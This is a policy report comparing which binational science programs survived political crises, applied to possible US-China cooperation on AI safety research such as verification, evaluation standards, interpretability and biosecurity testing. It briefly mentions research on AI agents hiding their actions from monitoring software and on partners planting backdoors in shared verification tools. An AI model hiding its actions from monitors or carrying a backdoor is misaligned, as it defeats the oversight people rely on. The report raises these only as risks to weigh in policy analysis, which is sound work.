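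CERN has a yearly budget of more than a billion Swiss francs, so it could afford the break, and it had almost a year to train replacements. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that the laboratory and its partners had to cover 2.3 million francs a year in running costs and replace parts worth 50 million for planned upgrades. The break was harder on individuals. About 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States, some because they had criticized the war and could not safely go home. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, though they could use CERN's data for another year.

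CERN made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, north of Moscow, which has sixteen member countries and its own agreement with CERN. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist at CERN, argued that the institute is international mainly in name, because Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. The institute also works with at least 78 Russian institutes under Western sanctions for trying to supply the military. Hannes Jung, a German physicist, defended the exception as a way to keep a channel of communication open.

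The vote suggests a less principled reason for keeping Dubna. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that excluding it required a two-thirds majority, which the council did not reach in June 2024. Only Hungary clearly opposed exclusion, but many countries abstained, which helped Dubna because the cooperation continued by default. The US-China science agreement lapses unless both governments act, so the same indecision would have ended it. CERN's remaining cooperation with Dubna is limited to existing projects, and Dubna cannot send new people.

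Gerson Sher, who spent fifty years promoting scientific exchange with Moscow for the US government and others, supported CERN's break with Russia because "It's a hot war." The war explains why cooperation that had lasted through the Cold War ended in 2024, but many of the same European governments are still building the ITER fusion reactor with Russia. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Brussels faces a dilemma over its reliance on Russian expertise and technology at ITER. ITER's founding agreement also has no provision for expelling a member, whereas CERN only had to let an agreement expire.

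### The programs side by side

The last three columns show whether the agreement, the funding and the joint science were still active in December 2026, or at the end of 1991 for programs with the Soviet Union. Many entries are judgment calls.

| Program | Money in advance | Parallel funding | Equal control | Low-sensitivity topic | Mutual dependence | Allied | Agreement | Funding | Joint science |
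|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Japan medicine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US-Israel foundation | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US-Soviet general science | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| US-Soviet health | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Reduced | Reduced |
| US-Soviet fusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
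| IIASA | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Resuming | Yes |
| US-China science agreement | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Little | Little |
| US-China clean energy | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| US-Russian laboratories | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Suspended | No | No |
| ISTC, with Russia | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
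| Space station | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CERN and Russia | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Only through Dubna |
| ITER | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the thirteen programs kept substantial joint science, counting the reduced work on health. Slightly more of the agreements survived, mainly because the US-China agreement is still in force, though little research happens under it.

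The US-Israel foundation is the strongest example in favor of committing money in advance. The main counterexample is the Clean Energy Research Center, which ended when its five-year plans ran out. An advance commitment seems to protect a program for about as long as the money lasts. That protection is useful but not essential, because the US-Japan program has run on yearly budgets since 1965.

Five of the eight programs with full parallel funding kept their joint science, compared with two of the other five. The US-Soviet fusion work is the best example, because American officials could continue it without paying Moscow anything. But the general science agreement was funded the same way and lapsed in 1982. Parallel funding probably helps most by keeping a program from turning into aid, which was the weakness of the laboratory partnership and the ISTC.

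Equal control shows the same split, five of eight survivors against two of five ended programs, but the individual cases make it look less important. The US-Israel board, where neither side can outvote the other, is evidence that it helps. But the clean energy center also had equal shares and joint planning, and nobody fought to keep it once leaders had stopped caring about it. The space station has lasted with NASA in the lead, though Russia's complaints about the laboratory program suggest that unequal control can do harm.

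Six of the seven programs on low-sensitivity topics kept their joint science, but only one of the other six did. Health research between the superpowers was among those that kept it. CERN was the exception among the seven, even though particle physics has little military use. The count depends on how the cases are labeled. The general science agreement and the US-China agreement could defensibly be called low in sensitivity too, which would change the count to six of nine. The laboratory partnership, which worked on the most sensitive subject of all, lasted longer than the clean energy center.

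Both programs with strong mutual dependence, the space station and ITER, have survived Russia's war in Ukraine. The best evidence that this dependence helps comes from 2014, when the same two governments faced the same crisis and spared the space station but not the cooperation between their nuclear laboratories. The European Mars rover is the strongest counterexample, because Europe suspended the partnership even though it needed a Russian rocket and lander. Dependence was one-sided in the program to secure Russian uranium. The United States needed Russia's permission to check whether the uranium was secure, which gave Russia a reason to feel watched, and Russia did not need American fences badly enough to keep the program.

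### Alliance, size, patrons and luck

The strongest rival explanation is that programs survive because the countries are allies, since both allied programs have survived by every measure. Allies have fewer reasons to end a program, and the US-Israel endowment may be more a sign of friendship than a cause of survival. But other US-Israel programs ended while the foundation continued, and the fusion and space station programs have lasted without an alliance.

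A small program is easier for politicians to overlook, both when they want something to cut and when it needs renewal. Small size may have helped the US-Japan program, which has given members of Congress little to object to. It did not protect IIASA, which cost the United States only about $2 million a year and still drew the attention of the Reagan White House. The Energy Department was paying $2.5 million a year for the clean energy center when it ended, while the space station continues and costs NASA more than $3 billion.

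A program is easier to renew when it has a powerful patron. By 1986 half the members of the Soviet Politburo had trained and worked as scientists or engineers, and leading physicists could argue for cooperation to the country's top leaders. Lisa Bergstrom, writing in WMD Junction, contends that the physicists' successors had lost that influence by 2010, when politicians from the security services dominated the Kremlin. Tens of thousands of Russian scientists had benefited from the ISTC, but they could not protect it. Rosatom, which coordinated Russia's participation, had become a commercial company and found the job a burden.

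This explanation also fits the clean energy center, which had lost its presidential backing by the time it ended. It fits the American side of the nuclear partnership less well. Sam Nunn, one of the two senators who created the threat-reduction program, was still campaigning for it in 2013, and several former laboratory directors agreed with him. They could do little because the refusal came from Moscow, and a program between two governments needs a patron in each.

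Luck also decided some outcomes. A proposal to cancel the American space station failed by one vote in the House of Representatives in 1993. CERN's agreement with Russia expired in the third year of the war. If its five-year term had ended in late 2021, it would probably have renewed automatically until 2026, and the council would have had to end it early rather than let it expire. The US-Soviet energy agreement came up for renewal six months after martial law began in Poland, and it might have been renewed if the date had fallen two years earlier or later.

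### What so few cases can show

These programs are not a random sample. Historians and auditors mostly write about programs that lasted a long time, cost a lot or ended in a public quarrel, so programs that ended quietly in their first years are missing. Those missing programs might have had joint boards and harmless topics as often as the survivors did. The cases also overlap, since the United States was a partner in twelve of the thirteen and the same invasion of Afghanistan strained four of them.

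With so few cases, a feature can easily look perfect by accident. Suppose a feature has no effect at all and happens to appear in two of the thirteen programs, seven of which kept their joint science. The chance that both are survivors is

*7/13 × 6/12 ≈ 27%*

If six such features were independent, the chance that at least one would have a perfect score is 1 − 0.73⁶, or about 85%. Mutual dependence and alliance are each fully present in only two programs, both of which survived, so their perfect scores are weak evidence on their own. The score for mutual dependence is easier to believe because NASA acted on that dependence in 2014, when it exempted the space station.

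Comparing programs between the same partners is more useful than looking at the totals, because the partners, and often the crisis, are the same. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended its agreement with the Soviet Union on artificial hearts but let the one on energy lapse. Europe excluded Russia from CERN but kept it in ITER. Whether the partners were allies can't explain either difference, since each pair of programs involved the same partners.

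Five of the eleven programs outside the two allied ones kept their joint science. Low-sensitivity topics still seem to help, since four of the five programs with such topics survived, compared with one of the other six. Mutual dependence also still seems to help, although few research programs could create it. Parallel funding still has a modest advantage, with four of seven programs surviving, compared with one of four without it. Equal control makes almost no difference, with three of six programs surviving, compared with two of five without it.

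Endowments drop out entirely, because no rival pair in the table has had one, so their value between rivals is untested.

All five surviving programs between non-allied countries involve Moscow. The two US-China programs have little or no joint science left, even though both had parallel funding and equal control. The Soviet Union and the United States traded very little, so a joint laboratory rarely threatened a company's sales, whereas American and Chinese companies compete in many of the fields their scientists might study together. A feature that worked between Washington and Moscow could therefore fail between Washington and Beijing, even on a topic with no military use.

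## AI safety research that rivals already share, and what more they could

In late 2026 the United States and China have no joint research program in AI safety. Their governments have barely started a dialogue and have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. Their scientists do more together, writing papers, meeting at private conferences and signing shared lists of research priorities. These contacts lack the budget and joint panels of a binational program, but they help show which subjects the two countries might study together.

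### The official channels

The United States and China held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the disappointing result on a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was probably easy to agree on because neither side made its restraint depend on the other's.

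An American AI model helped restart the talks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that the company would not release the model publicly. It gave selected organizations access so they could protect their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, they agreed to open a government dialogue on AI.

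The US-China dialogue on AI began within trade talks. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York and excluded chip export controls from the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry later called this round the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2026).

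Using the trade talks has an advantage because senior officials were already meeting there for the eighth time. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the work on AI, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China has stopped talks over unrelated disputes before. After the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended dialogues on military affairs, law enforcement and climate change.

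The two governments described the dialogue slightly differently when they agreed on it and the incident channel in late September. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised one "in November 2026". The White House also said the dialogue was on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

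The incident channel is still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Existing hotlines have a poor record. Jay Kimmel (2026), a former American diplomat writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, recalls that when the US defense secretary tried to use a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the Chinese military did not connect the call.

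### Did the November exchange take place?

As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the exchange had happened. On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

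Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention a session of the dialogue. Five days later, Gilad Abiri (2026), in a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the dialogue as scheduled for November.

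Officials may have met quietly. The American side could also treat the technical conversations Rubio described as the exchange it had promised "by November". A late meeting would not be unusual, since the two governments have been late with most recent renewals of their science agreement. But it would be a weak start for a channel meant to carry urgent warnings.

### Dialogues between experts

Unofficial contacts are much more common. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, counted 12 track two dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel.

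One of the oldest dialogues, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, began in 2019 and has dealt mainly with military uses of AI. The participants have also worked on a glossary of AI terms, which is useful because the two sides can understand the same phrase differently. Kimmel points out that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may partly mean protecting China's own technology from foreign threats, while an American may hear a promise about how models behave. Officials face the same problem with the incident channel. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?* (2026), from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, argued that the governments had to agree on what counts as a major risk before they could coordinate anything else.

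The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, such as a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they recommended cooperation on verification.

The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a scientific meeting that Singapore hosted in 2025, gives rivals a common agenda. But helping to write a list of priorities does not commit a researcher to working on them with a competitor, which would usually require an employer's permission.

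| Channel | Who takes part | Who pays | Money for joint research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue and incident channel | Officials | Presumably each government, for its own side | None announced |
| Brookings-Tsinghua talks | Scholars and former officials | The host institutions and their donors | None known |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Leading scientists | Mainly private donors | None known |
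| Singapore Consensus | Scientists from universities, companies and governments | Singapore's government, for the founding meeting | None known |

These channels pay for meetings and documents. When American and Chinese scientists run experiments together, the money usually comes from their own universities, companies or national grants. Any of these sources can end without the other funders noticing, and nobody is responsible for replacing the money.

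The governments have cooperated on reviewing research. Bucknall and colleagues point to the interim international report on AI safety of May 2024, a British-led review involving 30 countries, including the United States and China. Such reviews are easier to share than new experiments because they rely mostly on published work. China is not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that began testing models together in 2024, so it takes no part in the closest existing example of joint official testing.

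### The risks of cooperation and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks for a country that studies AI safety with a rival. The joint work could make the most advanced AI more capable, including in dangerous ways. Even if it didn't, it could help the rival catch up. It could also expose secrets from outside AI, as when researchers need to know how a power grid works to estimate whether an AI system could attack it. Finally, a partner could abuse its access, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

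They then apply these risks to four areas in which governments or scientists have already proposed cooperation.

| Area | Example | Main danger | How it fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about chips or data center security | Less risky |
| Protocols | Agreeing on how to report an AI incident | A country shapes the rules to favor its own companies | Less risky |
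| Shared infrastructure | A computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build more powerful systems | Riskier |
| Evaluation | Testing a model for dangerous skills | A partner learns how to bring out those skills | Riskier |

Verification fares well because it usually confirms a claim that a developer has already made. Checking whether a developer used a particular set of data reveals less than trying to discover what data the model learned from, as a researcher evaluating it might. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors whose resolution everyone had agreed on in advance.

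Protocols fare well because they mostly contain what all the partners already know, so there is little to leak. Both countries also have experience to draw on, since Western developers have published safety frameworks and 17 Chinese companies signed a set of voluntary commitments in 2024.

Shared infrastructure is riskier mainly because it has so many uses. For example, a computing cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a powerful model. Simple testing software is much safer, and some of it is already public. Evaluation is riskier still when it concerns weapons or cyberattacks, but testing a model for bias or false statements reveals very little. Bucknall and colleagues therefore do not advise rivals to avoid infrastructure or evaluation altogether.

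These are reasoned judgments that nobody has yet tested in a real program. Two of the paper's authors work at the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they have an interest in such cooperation. The paper deliberately leaves out the benefits of each area, so a safe topic can still be a waste of money. Protocols are closer to diplomacy than to research, so a program that wanted to produce new science and follow the paper's advice closely would work mostly on verification.

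### How former officials and safety experts rank the topics

Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for a government dialogue on AI safety. Seven of the people were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six worked on AI safety or in track two dialogues. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on whether governments could make real progress and on how much that progress would matter.

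Both groups thought most of the topics were valuable, but the former officials were more pessimistic about progress. They thought only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software had a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats from AI; biosecurity controls on models; risks from terrorists and other non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

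Thirteen people from one diplomat's contacts and referrals are far too few to settle anything, and the former officials were all American. Still, their pessimism deserves some weight because they had seen similar talks fail.

Kimmel was asking what governments could usefully discuss, whereas Bucknall and colleagues were asking what scientists could safely study together. This difference helps explain why the poll seems to contradict their view that tests for weapons knowledge are some of the most sensitive work in the field. Two governments can agree that terrorists must not get help with a virus, and compare the safeguards they require, without showing each other any test questions. The choice between verification and biological risk as a topic therefore depends partly on whether a program is meant to produce research or to support diplomacy.

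The Singapore Consensus is too broad to settle which research rivals could share, since its four areas cover nearly all of technical AI safety. Its first edition called for more precise and repeatable ways to measure AI risks, and for secure systems that let outsiders test a model without seeing a company's secrets. Both would suit rivals better than most of the other research it covers, because they would let a country trust a result without trusting whoever produced it.

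### Verification methods

Suppose two countries agree that their developers will declare how they trained their largest models. A developer could save copies of a model at regular points during training, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector could then pick a few segments of the record at random, repeat that part of the training, and check that it leads from one saved copy to the next. If the developer has falsified a fraction *f* of the segments and the inspector repeats *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

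*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

If 5% of the segments in a training record are falsified, an inspector who repeats 60 segments chosen at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified segment. For a record of 10,000 segments, that means redoing only 0.6% of the training.

The two countries would exchange the procedure, the software and the results of trials on harmless models, but would not need to exchange anything that makes a model better. The inspections themselves are the danger, because anyone who repeats a segment needs the model and its data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Visits to a data center could also reveal its chips and security systems. Much of the research would therefore go into sealed computers that run the check and report only whether it passed. As in the Joint Verification Experiment on nuclear tests, each side could decide in advance what the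 other would see.

A partner might also build a backdoor into the verification tools so that it could pass inspections while cheating. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would help guard against backdoors, but no procedure of this kind can find a training run that a developer never declared.

Politicians have less reason to support verification research, because there is not yet an agreement to verify. Kimmel thinks China may see proposals to declare computing power as an attempt to hold it back. Governments might pay for the research anyway, since they are unlikely to accept limits they cannot check. But researchers would find it hard to show results to a skeptical legislature in the first few years.

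### Evaluation standards

Developers can test the same model and get very different results. If a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 20% of attempts, a company that gives it one attempt per task would report a success rate of 20%, while one that gives it ten attempts and counts any success would report about 89%. Without a common testing standard, each government could badly misjudge the risk when reading the other's safety reports.

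A joint project could set rules for how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, who scores its answers and how to check that the questions were not in its training data. Most of this is safe to share, and Chinese and American researchers could test the rules on models that anyone can download, so neither side would have to give the other access to its best system.

The methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model are much more sensitive. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it considerably better at many tasks. Such a discovery helps testers measure what a model could do if misused, but it also lets anyone who learns of it get better results from the model. A good test of a dangerous skill can also serve as a target for developers who want to build that skill.

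Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models before release falls into this riskier area. That does not make the plan a mistake, but officials will have to separate rules for running and reporting a test from techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. They will need technical experts at the talks to do this. In Geneva, the two delegations did not both include such experts.

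### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to work out why it gives the answers it does. They hope eventually to tell whether a model is hiding something, which behavioral tests can't reliably show. The partners would exchange software, methods and findings. They could work entirely on public models, and China is a good partner for that because its developers release most of their models openly.

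The findings can have unplanned uses. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described small mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Later that year, Stanford researchers used tests of the same skill to help design H3, a type of model intended to handle long texts with less computation. More efficient designs are especially valuable to developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips, and American export controls are meant to put Chinese companies in that position.

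Bucknall and colleagues do not examine interpretability, but by their criteria it would probably do worse than verification. Nobody can know beforehand which finding will lead to a better model, so a joint committee could not screen out the sensitive projects at the start. But the Anthropic work and the Stanford work were both published openly, so Chinese engineers could read them without any joint program.

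### Tests for dangerous biological knowledge

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers usually work with specialists to write questions, and sometimes compare how well people do a related task with and without the model. Sharing the full test would be reckless because the questions show which steps specialists consider hardest, and the answers may explain how to get past them. Each government could also learn from the scores how useful its rival's models might be to a weapons program.

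The partners could safely share much of the information surrounding the test. They could compare which types of threat each developer checks for, how many specialists take part, what score triggers extra safeguards, and how often those safeguards fail. They could also study methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, using harmless knowledge as a stand-in. If a method removes the plots of a series of novels from a model, and retraining does not easily restore them, it may be worth trying in private on knowledge of virology.

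The subject has the strongest political case of the four, because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. But either government could still want them for itself. The Soviet Union helped to eradicate smallpox while secretly developing it as a weapon. American officials would have to assume that a Chinese partner might pass on anything it learned, and Chinese officials would assume the same about the Americans.

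### The objection that safety makes a rival stronger

The most serious objection to all this work is capability spillover, which RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) sets out in detail. Some safety methods are directly useful for other purposes. Training on human feedback can teach a model to respect freedom and equality, but it can teach the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party equally well. Developers can repurpose other methods, for example by using a test of hacking skills to train a model to hack better. Still others, such as interpretability, may produce insights that lead to better models years later.

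Even research on harmless-looking topics can still help a rival by making its AI more reliable. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can let a driver go faster and take more risks. Armies and power companies hesitate to use AI partly because it is unpredictable. If American research made Chinese systems easier to control, China might put them in more weapons and critical infrastructure, which would make it a stronger competitor. Those systems could still be unreliable enough to start a military crisis or cause an accident that spread beyond China's borders.

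American officials have reasoned this way before. They shared ideas about safety devices for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union but refused to share the technology with Pakistan, because they feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to launch readiness.

The exchange might also be lopsided. RAND judged in early 2025 that the United States was clearly ahead in technical safety research, so American researchers would probably teach more than they learned, as American scientists had in their exchanges with the Soviet Union. China's skilled researchers would presumably make most of the same discoveries eventually. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. This is a reasonable point, because a short delay matters much more when each generation of models helps to build the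 next than it does in a slow field.

### What defenders can answer

The seatbelt argument depends on how much China would hold back without American help. Leaving aside any military advantage, the expected harm from accidents is

*amount of use × expected harm per use*

If a safety method halves the harm per use, sharing it reduces total harm as long as China's use of AI less than doubles in response. That much growth seems unlikely for chatbots and office software, because Chinese companies are already spreading their models as widely as they can. It is quite possible for weapons, since commanders may be waiting for this kind of reliability. The objection is therefore strong against joint work on controlling autonomous systems in combat, but fairly weak against work on the failures of models that millions of people already use.

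It is weakest against verification and rules for reporting test results, which do little to make a model smarter or more obedient.

A program could also commit to publishing all of its results. Chinese laboratories would then get no findings that weren't available to everyone else, and critics could inspect everything the program produced. American companies and universities already publish much safety research that Chinese developers can read. Anyone who opposes a joint interpretability paper because of its findings should also oppose the same paper when Americans publish it alone, but few American politicians oppose such papers.

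Publishing research rebuts the charge that a program secretly helps China, but not the charge that the research is too useful to release at all. Tests for biological weapons cannot be published, because they would be more dangerous if made public than if shared only with Beijing. Publication also doesn't stop visitors from picking up know-how. To limit that, a program could have each side run the same published experiment in its own laboratory and meet only to compare results. This would protect more, but it would also give up some of the benefit of working together, as the Clean Energy Research Center did.

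RAND recommends starting with nontechnical subjects, such as how to manage risks, where to set red lines, and what governments have learned from running safety institutes. In these discussions, the United States could learn from China about incident reporting. All three of the Chinese AI regulations that RAND examined required it in some form, while American officials were still debating it. Early contact could also make later cooperation possible. RAND notes that American and Soviet experts already knew each other when the United States shared its ideas about nuclear safety devices, and that the lack of such contacts made it harder to share those ideas with China and Pakistan.

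MacCarthy and Schonander, writing after the dialogue restarted in May 2026, go further. They want technical experts to meet regularly about a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable software. Neither side would bargain or make its own safety work conditional on the other's. The agenda would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models, but it would include the security of open models, an unsolved technical problem with which Chinese developers have plenty of experience.

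Talks that start with nontechnical subjects may never reach technical ones. Kimmel reports that some American critics think China often likes long negotiations because they delay any change. Both governments could be content to announce a dialogue every year and do little else. The incident channel offers a way to avoid this. Once officials agree on what counts as an incident, scientists in both countries could take the same public model, stage the same kinds of failure, and measure how often their monitoring tools detect them. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model to take part in this research.

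## Designing a joint AI safety research fund

Joint experiments by American and Chinese scientists on public models would need several years of funding, a way to choose projects, and a plan for a crisis between the governments. Older binational programs provide examples of how to handle all three, but some of their methods work less well for AI because companies own the best systems, results go out of date within months, experiments need scarce computing power, and armies can use some of the findings.

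### Which older mechanisms AI weakens

When the United States and the Soviet Union shared fusion research, each government could tell its own laboratories to admit visitors, but the leading AI models belong to private companies. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that developers like itself are in a unique position to do safety research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI has an interest in that view, but outside researchers do have much less access. Private ownership weakens an umbrella agreement most, because a government's promise of "best efforts" does not bind a company. It also weakens a parity board, because the members could vote to study a model that neither government can provide access to.

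Each government also lacks a single body that could negotiate with the companies on its behalf. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* (2026) points out that neither has an institution with both the technical ability to test models and authority over national security.

Rapid AI progress causes the most trouble for committees and long research plans. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the hacking skills of two recent Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The US-Israel foundation takes proposals in each field every other year, so an AI fund on the same schedule could easily pay for studies of models that people had stopped using. Funders can move faster. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes how an alignment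 research group went from a first conversation with a philanthropic funder to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Two governments will never be that quick, but their board could approve topics several years at a time and let a joint panel award grants every few months.

Parallel funding depends on each government being able to buy what its scientists need. American export controls may prevent China from buying the best chips even if it has the money. The partners also can't copy the space station, where each partner supplies equipment the other lacks, when one partner's law restricts that equipment. The controls can tighten or loosen quickly, so a research budget based on one year's rules could be badly wrong the next. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until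 2028 or 2029.

Choosing harmless topics at the start works less well when research can have military value. Research on hepatitis stays harmless for decades, but a study of how AI agents hide their actions from monitoring software could become useful to military hackers before it ends. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about safeguards, which may look sufficient until a technology's security risks become clearer, as happened with nuclear physics. A joint panel for AI would therefore need the power to pause a project partway through.

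### The computing gap

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centers with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia and estimate how much power the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips probably filled the buildings.

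The central estimate for the Chinese site is about 113,000 Huawei chips, with as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common yardstick. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing power of the central estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, which would be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

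Comparing two buildings is a poor way to compare two countries, since China could spread its chips over more sites. But chip production is also unequal. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, though Epoch AI expects its gap with Nvidia to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per unit of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times.

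A joint research fund could choose experiments for which this gap matters little, though it could not close the gap. The Horinger site cost about $6.4 billion, or roughly $79,000 for each H100's worth of computing. At that price, a fund that spent $20 million on hardware would get the equivalent of about 250 H100s, or 0.3% of the site's computing power. The fund could use that to test public models or study their internal calculations, but not to train a leading model. China has more than enough chips for such tests and studies.

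### The Alignment Project

LawAI's *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for international AI bodies into seven types, one of which is joint research. The closest working example is the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic and several charities were among the founding partners, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at more than £27 million in February 2026.

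UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. It funded 60, or about 7% of the applications, within seven months of the launch.

The partners pay very different amounts. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organization, committed $1 million, a few percent of the total, and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto was among the grant winners. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, and says its money does not influence the selection. This arrangement is a useful precedent for countries with unequal resources, although Britain runs the program and the other partners do not have equal votes.

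Some people in the British technology industry think the fund relies too much on foreign technology giants. One of them, quoted in Capacity's *OpenAI, Microsoft boost UK Alignment Project*, is Mark Boost, who runs a British cloud company that competes with some of those giants. A more serious objection is that nobody has promised to keep funding the program. In February the institute said applications for a second round would open in the summer. By August the program's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said applications were closed and a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Even a popular program between friendly countries can lose momentum within a year if it needs new money for each round.

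### Proposals for joint US-China institutions

A National Interest article proposes an institute modeled on IIASA, with American and Chinese funding and a staff from around the world. The article argues that this would require little trust because most alignment research is public. But IIASA's researchers could manage with antiquated computers, whereas an AI institute would need advanced chips in a building where Chinese scientists worked. American officials could easily see that as a way around export controls. The article also suggests a weaker arrangement, in which each government funds grants at home and the scientists meet once a year. Rivals are more likely to accept that version because there is no shared building to argue over.

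In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, published by the law and security site Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose a much more ambitious project, a lab shared by the two countries. They argue that a race for the most powerful AI is dangerous because the losing country might attack before its rival finishes. An agreement not to build it, like the agreements that limit missiles, would sacrifice enormous civilian benefits. But they say a model is easy to copy, so the leader could share it and let the other country catch up at once.

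A simple promise to share would not be believable, because either country could keep its best model secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory so well funded that no other laboratory could match it. It would build one model and adapt it separately for each country. The governments would also split the computing power for running models about equally between them.

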